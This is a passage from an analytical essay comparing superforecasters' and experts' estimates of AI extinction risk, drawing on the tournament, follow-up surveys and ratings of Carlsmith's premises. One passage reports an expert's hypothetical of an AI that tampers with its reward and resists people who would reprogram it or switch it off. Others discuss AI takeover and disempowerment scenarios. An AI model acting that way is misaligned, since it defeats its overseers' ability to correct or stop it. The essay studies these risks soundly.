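The same doubt applies to the finding, in the journal article by Karger and colleagues, that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Misjudging what other people thought does not necessarily mean that they misjudged the danger.

### Percentages, odds and earlier estimates

People find it hard to put a number on a very unlikely event, as a survey that the organisers ran alongside the tournament illustrates. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

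In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X" and gave them examples of events with known odds, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn American becoming president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

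The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results can't separate their effects. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may think a suitable answer has many zeros, while a blank percentage may suggest a number between 1 and 99. Either way, most respondents seem to have had no settled estimate before they took the survey.

The survey covered members of the public. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it had probably mattered less for tournament participants, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's could still be larger than the gap between the superforecasters'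 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If asking for percentages does inflate estimates of small risks, even the superforecasters' low figure could be too high.

A second possible influence was the background material for the AI question, which listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Seeing these numbers may have pulled participants' own estimates towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the most pessimistic respectable opinions and had hesitated to go above them. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's six-step calculation with their own numbers.

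The experts' 3% is close enough to the listed figures to make anchoring a reasonable suspicion, though many of the experts would have known those estimates already. Anchoring explains the superforecasters' median less well. They saw the same list, but their median was less than a tenth of its most common figure, so if the list influenced them at all, it probably raised their estimates.

### Participants' accounts of the tournament

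Several participants later described the discussions in online comments, some of them scathing. One believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, but said they were not one. They reported that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion, and that one member held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and had seen one predict that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. A third participant had applied after reading about the tournament on a blog, but lost interest during the first group stage and asked to withdraw. They complained of having to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 questions.

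Other participants gave kinder accounts or criticised different people. One said that the best discussions came in the later stages, which those who left early missed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive but saw little benefit after a couple of weeks. He blamed the tournament for spreading the arguments over 59 questions when a few central disagreements about AI needed sustained attention. A participant on the opposite side complained that most of those worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the serious critiques of their position.

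One biology expert, having nothing to add on AI, admitted going along with everyone else's predictions. Such deference means there were fewer independent opinions than participants.

The work was also slow. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The organisers later gave a smaller group more time to discuss only AI.

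These recollections come from a few of the 169 participants, and people with a grievance may be more likely to write about the tournament. The claim that some participants were wrongly classed as superforecasters also conflicts with the organisers' account that every superforecaster had either earned the title in earlier research or done very well in later tournaments.

A few absurd answers would barely affect the medians. If ten of the 88 superforecasters had carelessly entered zero, removing them would move the median up by only five places in the ranking. But a shift of five places can still change the figure. Hadshar gives a median tournament forecast of 0.225%, rather than 0.38%, for the 78 superforecasters who also answered the later survey. With a slightly different group, the median could easily have been 0.2% or 0.5%, though it is unlikely to have been 3%. If participation was as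 thin as the critics say, that weakens the finding that months of argument changed few minds more than it weakens the medians, because many people may never have seen the best arguments on the other side.

### Who the experts were

The most common objection to the experts' figures is that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to join that movement, make the subject their career and spend months on a tournament about it. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion of the results, argued that the median estimate among all specialists is therefore probably lower than the one the tournament reported.

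That may well be true, but the 3% estimate could still be right. Someone may attend meetups because they studied the arguments and found them convincing. The 42% also covers experts in every field, including nuclear weapons and climate, so the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower. Comparing AI experts who had attended meetups with those who had not would test the objection more directly.

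Selection could have affected the superforecasters too. They earned their title on questions where sudden, unprecedented change is rare, and such questions may favour people who are slow to expect it. The same forum discussion mentions Samotsvety, whose members have excellent forecasting records and much higher estimates of AI risk.

Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters. Only 39 of the 80 experts completed all four stages, a loss of 51%, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters, a loss of 19%. The organisers kept the forecasts of people who left, but the experts who remained to argue in the mixed teams may have been unusually committed, which would have made them harder to persuade.

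### The Unjournal's review

The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research outside the journal system, issued two evaluations of the working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. It later had the AI model Claude compare the working paper with the journal version. Nobody has verified the resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, but it quotes The Unjournal's summary of the criticisms. These include doubts about the choice of experts, the lack of training in forecasting rare events, the possible effect of dropouts, and anchoring on the earlier estimates that participants saw.

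Another criticism was that the paper's confidence intervals failed to capture the real uncertainty. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the lower end, which looks very precise. But the interval measures only how far the median might move with a different sample of similar people. It leaves out how unsure each forecaster was and any error they all shared.

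According to the comparison, the authors gave The Unjournal no written response, and the journal version left the statistical methods almost unchanged. It did acknowledge a possible design mistake. Participants could see each other's forecasts early on and were not always anonymous after the first stage, and people find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a position in public. The article suggests keeping judgements anonymous throughout in future. But some participants wanted small teams and live conversation instead of a dozen unfamiliar usernames.

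### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and well-tested theories can give the probability of some other events. They think AI extinction has neither a past record nor such a theory, so estimates of it are only personal judgements expressed as numbers. They doubt that skill at forecasting everyday questions carries over to very rare events. They also object to governments imposing burdensome restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

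The argument that the experts' 3% estimate is too unreliable to justify restricting AI also applies to the superforecasters' 0.38%. By the same reasoning, that estimate would be too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defended publishing the numbers while accepting that the experts and the accurate forecasters might both be wrong. He said that without a shared set of probabilities to start from, people in policy debates find it much harder to see where they disagree. This defence works even if the figures are inaccurate, provided that readers treat them as a record of opinion.

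Another reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, since leaving a technology alone also reflects a view of how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly answer this, because some measures, such as better protection against cyberattacks, are worthwhile at almost any level of AI risk. But the case for other measures depends on how large the risk is. A long ban on training more powerful systems might be sensible if the chance of extinction were 2% and a serious waste if it were 1 in 30 million. The college graduates' median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the organisers changed how they asked the question.

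## What tournament participants doubted

Tournament participants were asked to forecast the overall probability of catastrophe or extinction from AI, but not the probability of each step leading to it. The best numerical evidence about the steps comes from a survey they completed afterwards, between November 2022 and February 2023. In it, they estimated how likely human extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The teams' written summaries contain no comparable numbers, but they give reasons for the forecasts.

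### Extinction risk if AGI arrives

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by Hadshar, gives the survey's definitions. "AGI" meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. "Transformative AI" meant a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%, compared with normal growth of about 3% a year.

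The table gives medians from the 78 superforecasters who took the survey and from 23 AI experts (21 in the first row). The first row shows what these same people had forecast in the tournament, so its medians differ from the main ones of 0.38% and 3%. The ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
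| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' risk estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI would arrive, and the experts' tripled. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from about ninefold to sixfold, a reduction of about 18% on a logarithmic scale. If they had disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive, the gap should have closed.

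The survey also asked how likely AGI was by 2070, which allows a second calculation. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the AI experts' was 20%. Multiplying each by the same group's risk after AGI gives the part of the extinction risk that passes through AGI by 2070:

Superforecasters: 0.13 × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 0.20 × 6% = 1.2%

The experts' product is about nine times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives is 1.5 times as high, and the remaining factor of 6 comes from their estimates of what happens next. By this method, doubt about arrival accounts for 19% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, almost the same share as before.

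The rest of the superforecasters' 0.225%, about 0.1%, covers worlds without AGI by 2070. In those worlds, AGI might still arrive before 2100, or weaker systems might cause extinction. If the superforecasters accepted the experts' 20% for AGI and changed nothing else, their total would rise only to about 0.29%. If they kept their 13% for AGI but accepted the experts' 6% for extinction after AGI, it would rise to about 0.9%.

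The superforecasters' own estimates support the same conclusion. Their doubt that AGI will arrive by 2070 lowers their estimate of the risk by a factor of about eight. Their confidence that humanity would survive to 2100 even if AGI did arrive lowers it by a factor of 100, so a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI would still think survival 99% likely.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters, measured in percentage points, grows from 1.8 to 5 if AGI is assumed. Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that the better measure depends on the use. Ratios matter more to someone multiplying the probability by the damage, while percentage points matter more to someone trying to keep the risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%. Assuming AGI would push the experts' estimate above that ceiling, while the superforecasters' estimate would stay well below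 it.

### The extra century

Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 narrows the gap between superforecasters and experts more than assuming AGI does. With AGI assumed, the superforecasters' estimate triples from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters therefore place two-thirds of the risk in the twenty-second century, compared with one-seventh for the experts.

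Part of the superforecasters' doubt therefore seems to be about speed. AGI that appeared in 2069 would have only three decades to cause extinction before 2100. They may have had doubts about what AI can do, expecting AI systems to need several generations to build up enough factories, robots and political influence. Or they may have had doubts about how long correction can last, expecting precautions to hold for a while and eventually fail. The survey did not ask which they had in mind.

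### How far the conditional forecasts can be trusted

The most awkward problem is that the tournament and the survey worded their questions differently. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked people to assume AGI and then give the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause or giving further details. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds. On the assumption of AGI, superforecasters also gave 1% and AI experts gave 6%. Someone who read the survey question literally could have repeated an earlier answer about total risk, in which case the apparent rise would have little to do with AGI.

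Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of AI risk. Many respondents probably meant them that way, since the question opened with AGI. But even a few people who read the question literally could have moved the experts' median, which is based on 23 answers. The organisers did not pay for accuracy in this survey, and participants did not discuss it before answering. Some may have answered before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and others after. Good Judgment's later question about extinction, also conditional on AGI, is a separate check.

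The figures for transformative AI would attribute more of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates to disagreement about arrival. If transformative AI is assumed to arrive, the gap shrinks to threefold, which is half its original size on a logarithmic scale. The groups also disagreed more about whether it would arrive by 2070 than they did about AGI, with superforecasters at 3.8% and AI experts at 15%. However, when the same survey asked for the chance of transformative economic growth by 2100, the medians were only 3% and 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts also gave a lower risk of extinction with transformative AI than with AGI, although they thought transformative AI less likely to arrive. Perhaps they took very rapid growth as a sign that things were going well. The AGI answers do not contradict each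 other in this way, so they are the better basis for splitting the gap.

Even so, forecasters who assume AGI will arrive can still disagree about how powerful it will become. Software that can do any job as cheaply as a person might still be unable to outwit the world's armies. A commenter under Hadshar's post quotes McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, as guessing that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful it would become. Some of that disagreement would remain after everyone had assumed AGI, so faith in human institutions cannot explain all of the remaining four-fifths of the gap.

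### Capable AI without a transformed world

The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, which looks low beside some of their other answers. In the tournament, their median date for an "advanced AI" system was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. That single system had to pass a two-hour conversation test against suspicious judges, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters also gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed.

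Their answers also changed with the question format. Hadshar reports that about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it a probability of at least 50% by 2070. The two-year difference in dates is hardly enough to explain the gap.

The organisers also put the superforecasters' predictions about computing costs, spending and algorithms into Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that this gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, roughly nine times the probability the superforecasters gave when asked directly. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Cotra compares transformative AI to the Industrial Revolution and makes her own assumptions about how much computing power it needs. But the superforecasters evidently thought the computing power was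 much more likely to arrive than the economic upheaval.

Karger saw a similar pattern in the tournament forecasts. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that AI experts and superforecasters both expected AI to become much more capable but disagreed about what would follow, especially regulation and risk. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. He suggested one explanation, that the world might absorb new capabilities gradually and under regulation, so that growth never jumps.

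McCluskey's account conflicts with this one. He thought many superforecasters mistook recent progress for the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with someone who had found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, until McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both accounts could be partly right, because it is much easier for AI to pass the "advanced AI" test than to substitute fully for human labour. A superforecaster could expect AI to pass that test by 2060 and still regard talk of full substitution as hype.

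### The teams' reasons, sorted by step

Hadshar quotes many passages from the teams' written summaries on catastrophe and extinction. The table's middle column lists reasons for a lower risk estimate, and the right-hand column lists reasons for a higher one.

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive? | "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI." | "there are no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon" |
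| Will it be misaligned? | "It is unlikely that all AIs would have ill intent." | "research into AI safety, does not seem to be keeping pace" |
| Will people give it control? | "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." | "we will hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience" |
| Will regulation and defence work? | "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk" | "Humans may not be capable of acting quickly enough" |
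| Could it kill nearly everyone? | "It would be extremely difficult to kill everyone" | AGI will be "capable of developing technologies not currently contemplated" |

One team attributed its disagreement about when AGI would arrive to how far back its members looked. Members who expected AGI soon extended the trend of the previous year or two, while the others remembered some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Sceptics thought that larger versions of existing systems would not be enough and that AGI would need one or more scientific breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict.

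Some doubts about the arrival of AGI concerned society more than technology. Hadshar's list of reasons for long timelines includes recessions, wars and deliberate slowdowns. One team expected states, criminals and protesters to attack AI systems by corrupting their training data or sabotaging the buildings that house them. A low probability for AGI can therefore partly reflect an expectation that people will obstruct it.

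The quoted remark about ill intent doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument, which does not depend on malice. It also wrongly implies that a catastrophe would require every AI to be hostile. Other optimists made better points. They expected safety research to keep growing and thought some AI systems could act as checks on others. One team added that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no past cases to draw on.

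An AI expert on one team gave the most detailed argument for misalignment. A system trained to collect reward may find it easier to tamper with the source of the reward than to do the work. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off. The system could foresee this, and it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Another team cited a forecasting competition whose participants had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one benchmark with some connection to safety. The team admitted that a single benchmark is weak evidence that safety research is lagging.

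The teams' most concrete dispute over control was about nuclear weapons. One forecaster saw no reason to give AI access to them, because faster decisions would not remove the delays already involved in nuclear warfare, while a misread sensor could start a war. Another team replied that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, and might wrongly think AI less likely than people to launch by mistake. Both sides thought giving AI this access would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether governments would see the danger in time.

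One team argued that an AI planning to do without humans would first need chip factories, mines and robots. While it was acquiring them, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers would have a chance to stop it. A forecaster on another team thought that the few countries where most AGI researchers want to live could restrict their work by law. The pessimists answered that companies want quick profits and that the threat sounds too strange for people to take seriously. They added that people tend to worry more about personal risks such as cancer and car accidents than about a collective danger.

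Much of this depends on how fast AI improves. Some forecasters expected an AI of roughly human ability to redesign itself repeatedly and soon become far more capable than any person. Even alert legislators and generals would not have time to react if this took weeks, but they would have many chances if it took decades. A forecaster may therefore trust governments to correct failures only because of a technical prediction that AI will improve slowly.

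### Whether remote populations would survive

The argument about remote populations assumes that an AI is already killing people. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Those 10,000 would be twice the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people, fewer than one in a million of those now alive.

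According to this argument, hunting such people down would take an AI great effort, and it would have little reason to do so. Villagers in Papua New Guinea would be no threat to an AI that killed to prevent humans from switching it off. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AGI would hardly bother to exterminate. Another thought that even an AI single-mindedly making paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw materials.

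A third team went further and said that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. A tribe of a few hundred may be enough to avoid extinction in the ordinary sense, but it would not have met the tournament's threshold for survival.

The argument is much weaker against extinction as a side effect of an AI's actions than against deliberate killing. One forecaster imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another pointed out that computers run best at lower temperatures than people like, so a planet full of servers might become too cold to live on. These examples are speculative, but in both of them remoteness would not protect the villagers, because the AI would not need to find them or have any motive for killing them.

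The remote-populations argument is about an AI's physical reach and its reasons for using that reach, not about alignment or correction. A person could accept it and still believe that AGI is certain to arrive, that nobody can align it and that every attempt to stop it will fail. The argument also would not count against Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, because scattered survivors in a world run by AI would still have lost control of their future.

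The survival of remote groups helps explain why the superforecasters thought extinction so much less likely than catastrophe, but not why they gave catastrophe a much lower probability than the experts did. Other doubts about feasibility apply to catastrophe as well. One team noted that killing even 10% of humanity would be a huge logistical task. Another argued that an AI could not create a new disease by intelligence alone. It would have to run many laboratory experiments, then produce and spread the disease without help from its intended victims. The team had similar doubts about microscopic machines. A forecaster persuaded by these points could give catastrophe a low probability without any confidence in safety research or governments.

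### How much each reason counted

Nobody counted how many forecasters relied on each argument or measured how much it changed their estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research assistants and analysts had drawn the main themes from a huge amount of text, and that readers were seeing the researchers' interpretation of the discussion. The later teams also mixed superforecasters with experts, so a sceptical passage may have come from an expert.

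Hadshar lists two questions as central to the debate: whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it had a plausible way to cause catastrophe or extinction. Hadshar puts the other themes, including alignment and whether people would hand over control, under "other important arguments". The quotations come from nine teams, and the number of teams quoted on each theme roughly follows this division. Seven teams supply passages saying that killing so many people would be too hard or that remote groups would survive, and five supply passages saying that AGI needs a breakthrough. Four supply passages saying that people would not give AI dangerous powers. Only two supply the passages on successful regulation, and only two supply those on progress in alignment.

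These counts are weak evidence of what the forecasters believed, because the quotations are illustrations and a team that wrote more had more to quote. They are still some evidence against the view that the sceptics mainly trusted regulators or safety researchers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study with fewer participants and more time for each argument, also includes the difficulty of killing everyone and society's likely response among the sources of disagreement.

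## The superforecasters' estimates of the six premises

Unlike the tournament, the Good Judgment project asked superforecasters for a probability at each step of Carlsmith's argument. In the final round, in May 2023, their medians were higher than Carlsmith's for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, and much lower for High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

### How the project worked

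The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment. This meant the foundation was paying outsiders to review its own employee's report. Most reviewers gave much lower estimates than he did, even though agreeing with him might have pleased the funder.

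Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report, each working alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Unlike the AI experts in the tournament, these ten were also superforecasters. The reviewers completed nearly the same survey as the report's earlier readers, giving a probability for each premise and another for the whole argument. Good Judgment added a question about whether multiplying six probabilities had lowered their overall estimates.

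Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers and another 12 superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their forecasts. The questions reopened in May 2023 for a last round of updates. The final figures are medians of each person's latest forecast, even if that person had not updated it for months.

Carlsmith (2023) published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which gives each reviewer's solo probabilities but only medians for the team round.

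### The medians and the gap with Carlsmith

The last column of the table shows how to get from Carlsmith's figure to the team's.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Solo median, September 2022 | Team median, May 2023 | From Carlsmith to team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | × 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | × 1.1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | × 1.45 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | ÷ 2.6 |
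| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | ÷ 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | ÷ 2.4 |

The team's medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Its medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about 49 times lower than Carlsmith's 24.7%. Combining the team's figures for the first three premises with Carlsmith's for the last three gives 10.3%, double his total. Combining Carlsmith's figures for the first three with the team's for the last three gives 0.1%.

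On a logarithmic scale, Disempowerment accounts for 53% of the reduction in the last three premises, High-Impact Failures for 25% and Catastrophe for 22%. The team's higher figures for the first three premises offset a little under a fifth of that reduction.

The two technical steps, Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, multiply to 46% for the team and 26% for Carlsmith. The three mainly social steps multiply to 1.1% for the team and 21% for Carlsmith. So the team's lower total does not come from doubt that APS systems will arrive or that they will be hard to align. Two of the social steps, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, also depend on how capable the systems are.

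The team's 90% for Incentives rules out the simple explanation that superforecasters expected nobody to have much reason to build such systems. Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise was that narrow tools might be used instead, and the team apparently found that less likely than he did. But the premise covers only incentives to build, so the 90% doesn't show how strong the team thought a company's motives would be to delay a product that might act against its users.

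The superforecasters rated Alignment Difficulty higher than Carlsmith did, but an automatically generated summary under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his 2023 post lists it among the premises they rated lower. A commenter pointed out the error. It makes the superforecasters seem optimistic about alignment, although their median estimate puts the probability above 50% that safe systems will be much harder to build than tempting, unsafe ones.

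The division between premises is still somewhat arbitrary, because nobody defined "much harder" in Alignment Difficulty. A forecaster who reads it generously will give that premise a high probability, but will then imagine milder cases when estimating the damage that follows. A stricter forecaster will do the opposite, even though the two may agree completely about the future. Running totals are less sensitive to this, because a high answer at one premise and a low answer at the next cancel out.

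| All premises up to and including | Carlsmith | Solo medians multiplied | Team medians multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 20.8% | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The team gave a higher figure, 1%, when asked directly about the whole argument, so the bottom row understates its overall estimate. In the fourth row, the team's medians imply a 10.4% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Given such damage, Carlsmith's last two figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while the team's imply 2%. On a logarithmic scale, this later step accounts for about 92% of the gap between their totals. The team and Carlsmith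 broadly agreed on the chance of a very expensive AI disaster but disagreed about whether humanity would permanently lose control afterwards.

Carlsmith's figures are one person's and could be unusual. A dozen earlier reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, had answered nearly the same questions, though some skipped or combined premises. Their medians were 70% for Timelines, 80% for Incentives and 57.5% for Alignment Difficulty, which multiply to 32%. Their medians for the last three premises were 65%, 50% and 85%, which multiply to 28%. These reviewers were invited, not sampled from any profession. Still, compared with theirs, the superforecasters' answers look ordinary for the first three premises but unusual for the last three.

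### What the Timelines figure covers

The 80% probability for Timelines is much higher than the 13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070. Much of the difference comes from the definitions, since an APS system has to excel at only some tasks, a less demanding standard than replacing human labour in general.

Good Judgment also asked its team about AGI. The final medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2070 figure is half the team's probability for APS systems by the same date, and Carlsmith wondered whether the difference between the two thresholds could justify so large a gap. The 2070 figure is also about three times the tournament superforecasters' 13%. These two estimates came from different people, and many of the tournament's participants may have answered before ChatGPT was released, while Good Judgment's last round came two months after GPT-4's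 release.

The 40% also matters for the later premises. If AGI always counts as an APS system, the team expected AGI by 2070 in only about half of the futures where APS systems are feasible. Some of its doubt about Disempowerment could then be technical, because weaker systems might be able to do expensive damage but not take control. This could explain only part of the disagreement. If disempowerment were impossible without AGI, and half of the futures with a trillion dollars of damage contained AGI, the team's 5% would imply 10% in the half with AGI, still a quarter of Carlsmith's 40%. AGI would presumably make that much damage more likely, in which case more than half of the futures with the damage would contain AGI and the adjustment would be smaller.

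### Twenty-one separate sets of answers

A set of medians may not match any one forecaster's views. Half the group might have thought that APS systems would never be built, and the other half that governments would easily control them. Such a split would be visible in the solo answers but not in the medians alone.

Eighteen of the 21 reviewers gave their lowest probability to one of the last three premises. Disempowerment was lowest for ten of them, High-Impact Failures for four and Catastrophe for one. The other three either had a tie between two of these premises or gave answers too vague to separate them. Two reviewers gave their lowest probability to an earlier premise, one giving Timelines 5% and the other giving Alignment Difficulty 10%. One more had Timelines and Disempowerment tied for lowest at 20%, and nobody put Incentives lowest.

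The next table compares the reviewers' estimates with Carlsmith's for each premise, and lists separate medians for the AI experts and the non-experts. One non-expert gave no probability for Alignment Difficulty, and only rough answers, such as "Less than .5%", for the last two premises.

| Premise | Reviewers above Carlsmith | Same | Below | AI experts' median | Non-experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
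| Timelines | 11 | 0 | 10 | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 12 | 1 | 8 | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 12 | 3 | 5 | 65% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 2 | 0 | 19 | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 2 | 1 | 18 | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 6 | 3 | 12 | 20% | 95% |

Reviewers split almost evenly over Timelines, but a large majority gave lower estimates than Carlsmith for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates for the last three premises gives 21 products, all below Carlsmith's 24.7%. The highest is 20.6% and the median is just under 1%.

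Multiplying each solo reviewer's own answers to the first three premises gives a median of 14.4%, with 11 of the 21 reviewers below Carlsmith's 20.8%. Multiplying the solo medians for those premises instead gives 28.7%, which makes the reviewers look more worried than Carlsmith about those steps. The results differ because different people doubted different premises. Many gave a low number for one of the first three, and taking a median at each premise removes those numbers. For a typical solo reviewer, doubt about the early premises lowered the total a little, but doubt about the later ones lowered it far more.

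The AI experts gave the technical premises higher probabilities than the non-experts did. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 44%, compared with 20% for the non-experts, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. But the experts were much more doubtful that a trillion dollars of damage would follow (the High-Impact Failures premise). People who knew more about AI seem to have taken its capabilities more seriously, but also to have expected people to avoid or limit the worst failures. The pattern is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the experts' answers on High-Impact Failures ranged from 0.001% to 80%.

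The reviewer who gave 0.001% had put both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty at 100%. This person was sure that there would be strong reasons to build APS systems and that aligned ones would be much harder to make than misaligned ones, but was almost as sure that no trillion-dollar failure would follow. The reasoning is not public, because this reviewer was one of four AI experts, out of ten, who declined to release their reviews. All 11 non-experts agreed to release theirs, so the published explanations represent the non-experts better than the experts.

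The Catastrophe premise divided the two subgroups most sharply. Seven of the 11 non-experts gave it at least 95%, and six of the ten experts gave it 20% or less. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. The two subgroups are much closer without this premise. The probabilities of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment multiply to 1.8% for the experts and 4% for the non-experts, compared with 26% for Carlsmith.

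### Two forecasters with the same total

Non-experts 2 and 9 both gave the whole argument a probability of 0.1%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Each running total in the table is the product of that forecaster's answers up to and including that premise.

| Premise | Non-expert 2 | Running total | Non-expert 9 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Incentives | 50% | 2.5% | 99% | 89% |
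| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 1.25% | 50% | 45% |
| High-Impact Failures | 25% | 0.31% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.13% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.12% | 75% | 0.05% |

Non-expert 2 thought APS systems were very unlikely by 2070, but gave disempowerment the same probability as Carlsmith did if the systems arrived and the argument's next steps came true. Non-expert 9 expected the systems to arrive and put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at nearly 7%, but gave only a 1% chance that such damage would grow into a permanent loss of control.

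Non-experts 2 and 9 should react very differently to the same evidence. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible and changed nothing else, Non-expert 2's product would rise twentyfold, to 2.4%, while Non-expert 9's would rise only from 0.050% to 0.056%. Evidence that governments could not contain a rogue system would move Non-expert 9 much more than Non-expert 2. If Non-expert 9 adopted Non-expert 2's 40% estimate for Disempowerment, Non-expert 9's product would rise from 0.05% to 2%.

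Most of the group resembled Non-expert 9 more than Non-expert 2. Only five of the 21 gave Timelines a probability below 35%, and all five also gave High-Impact Failures a lower probability than Carlsmith did. One of them, an AI expert, gave Timelines 9% and High-Impact Failures 2%.

### Whether the reviewers treated the premises as conditional

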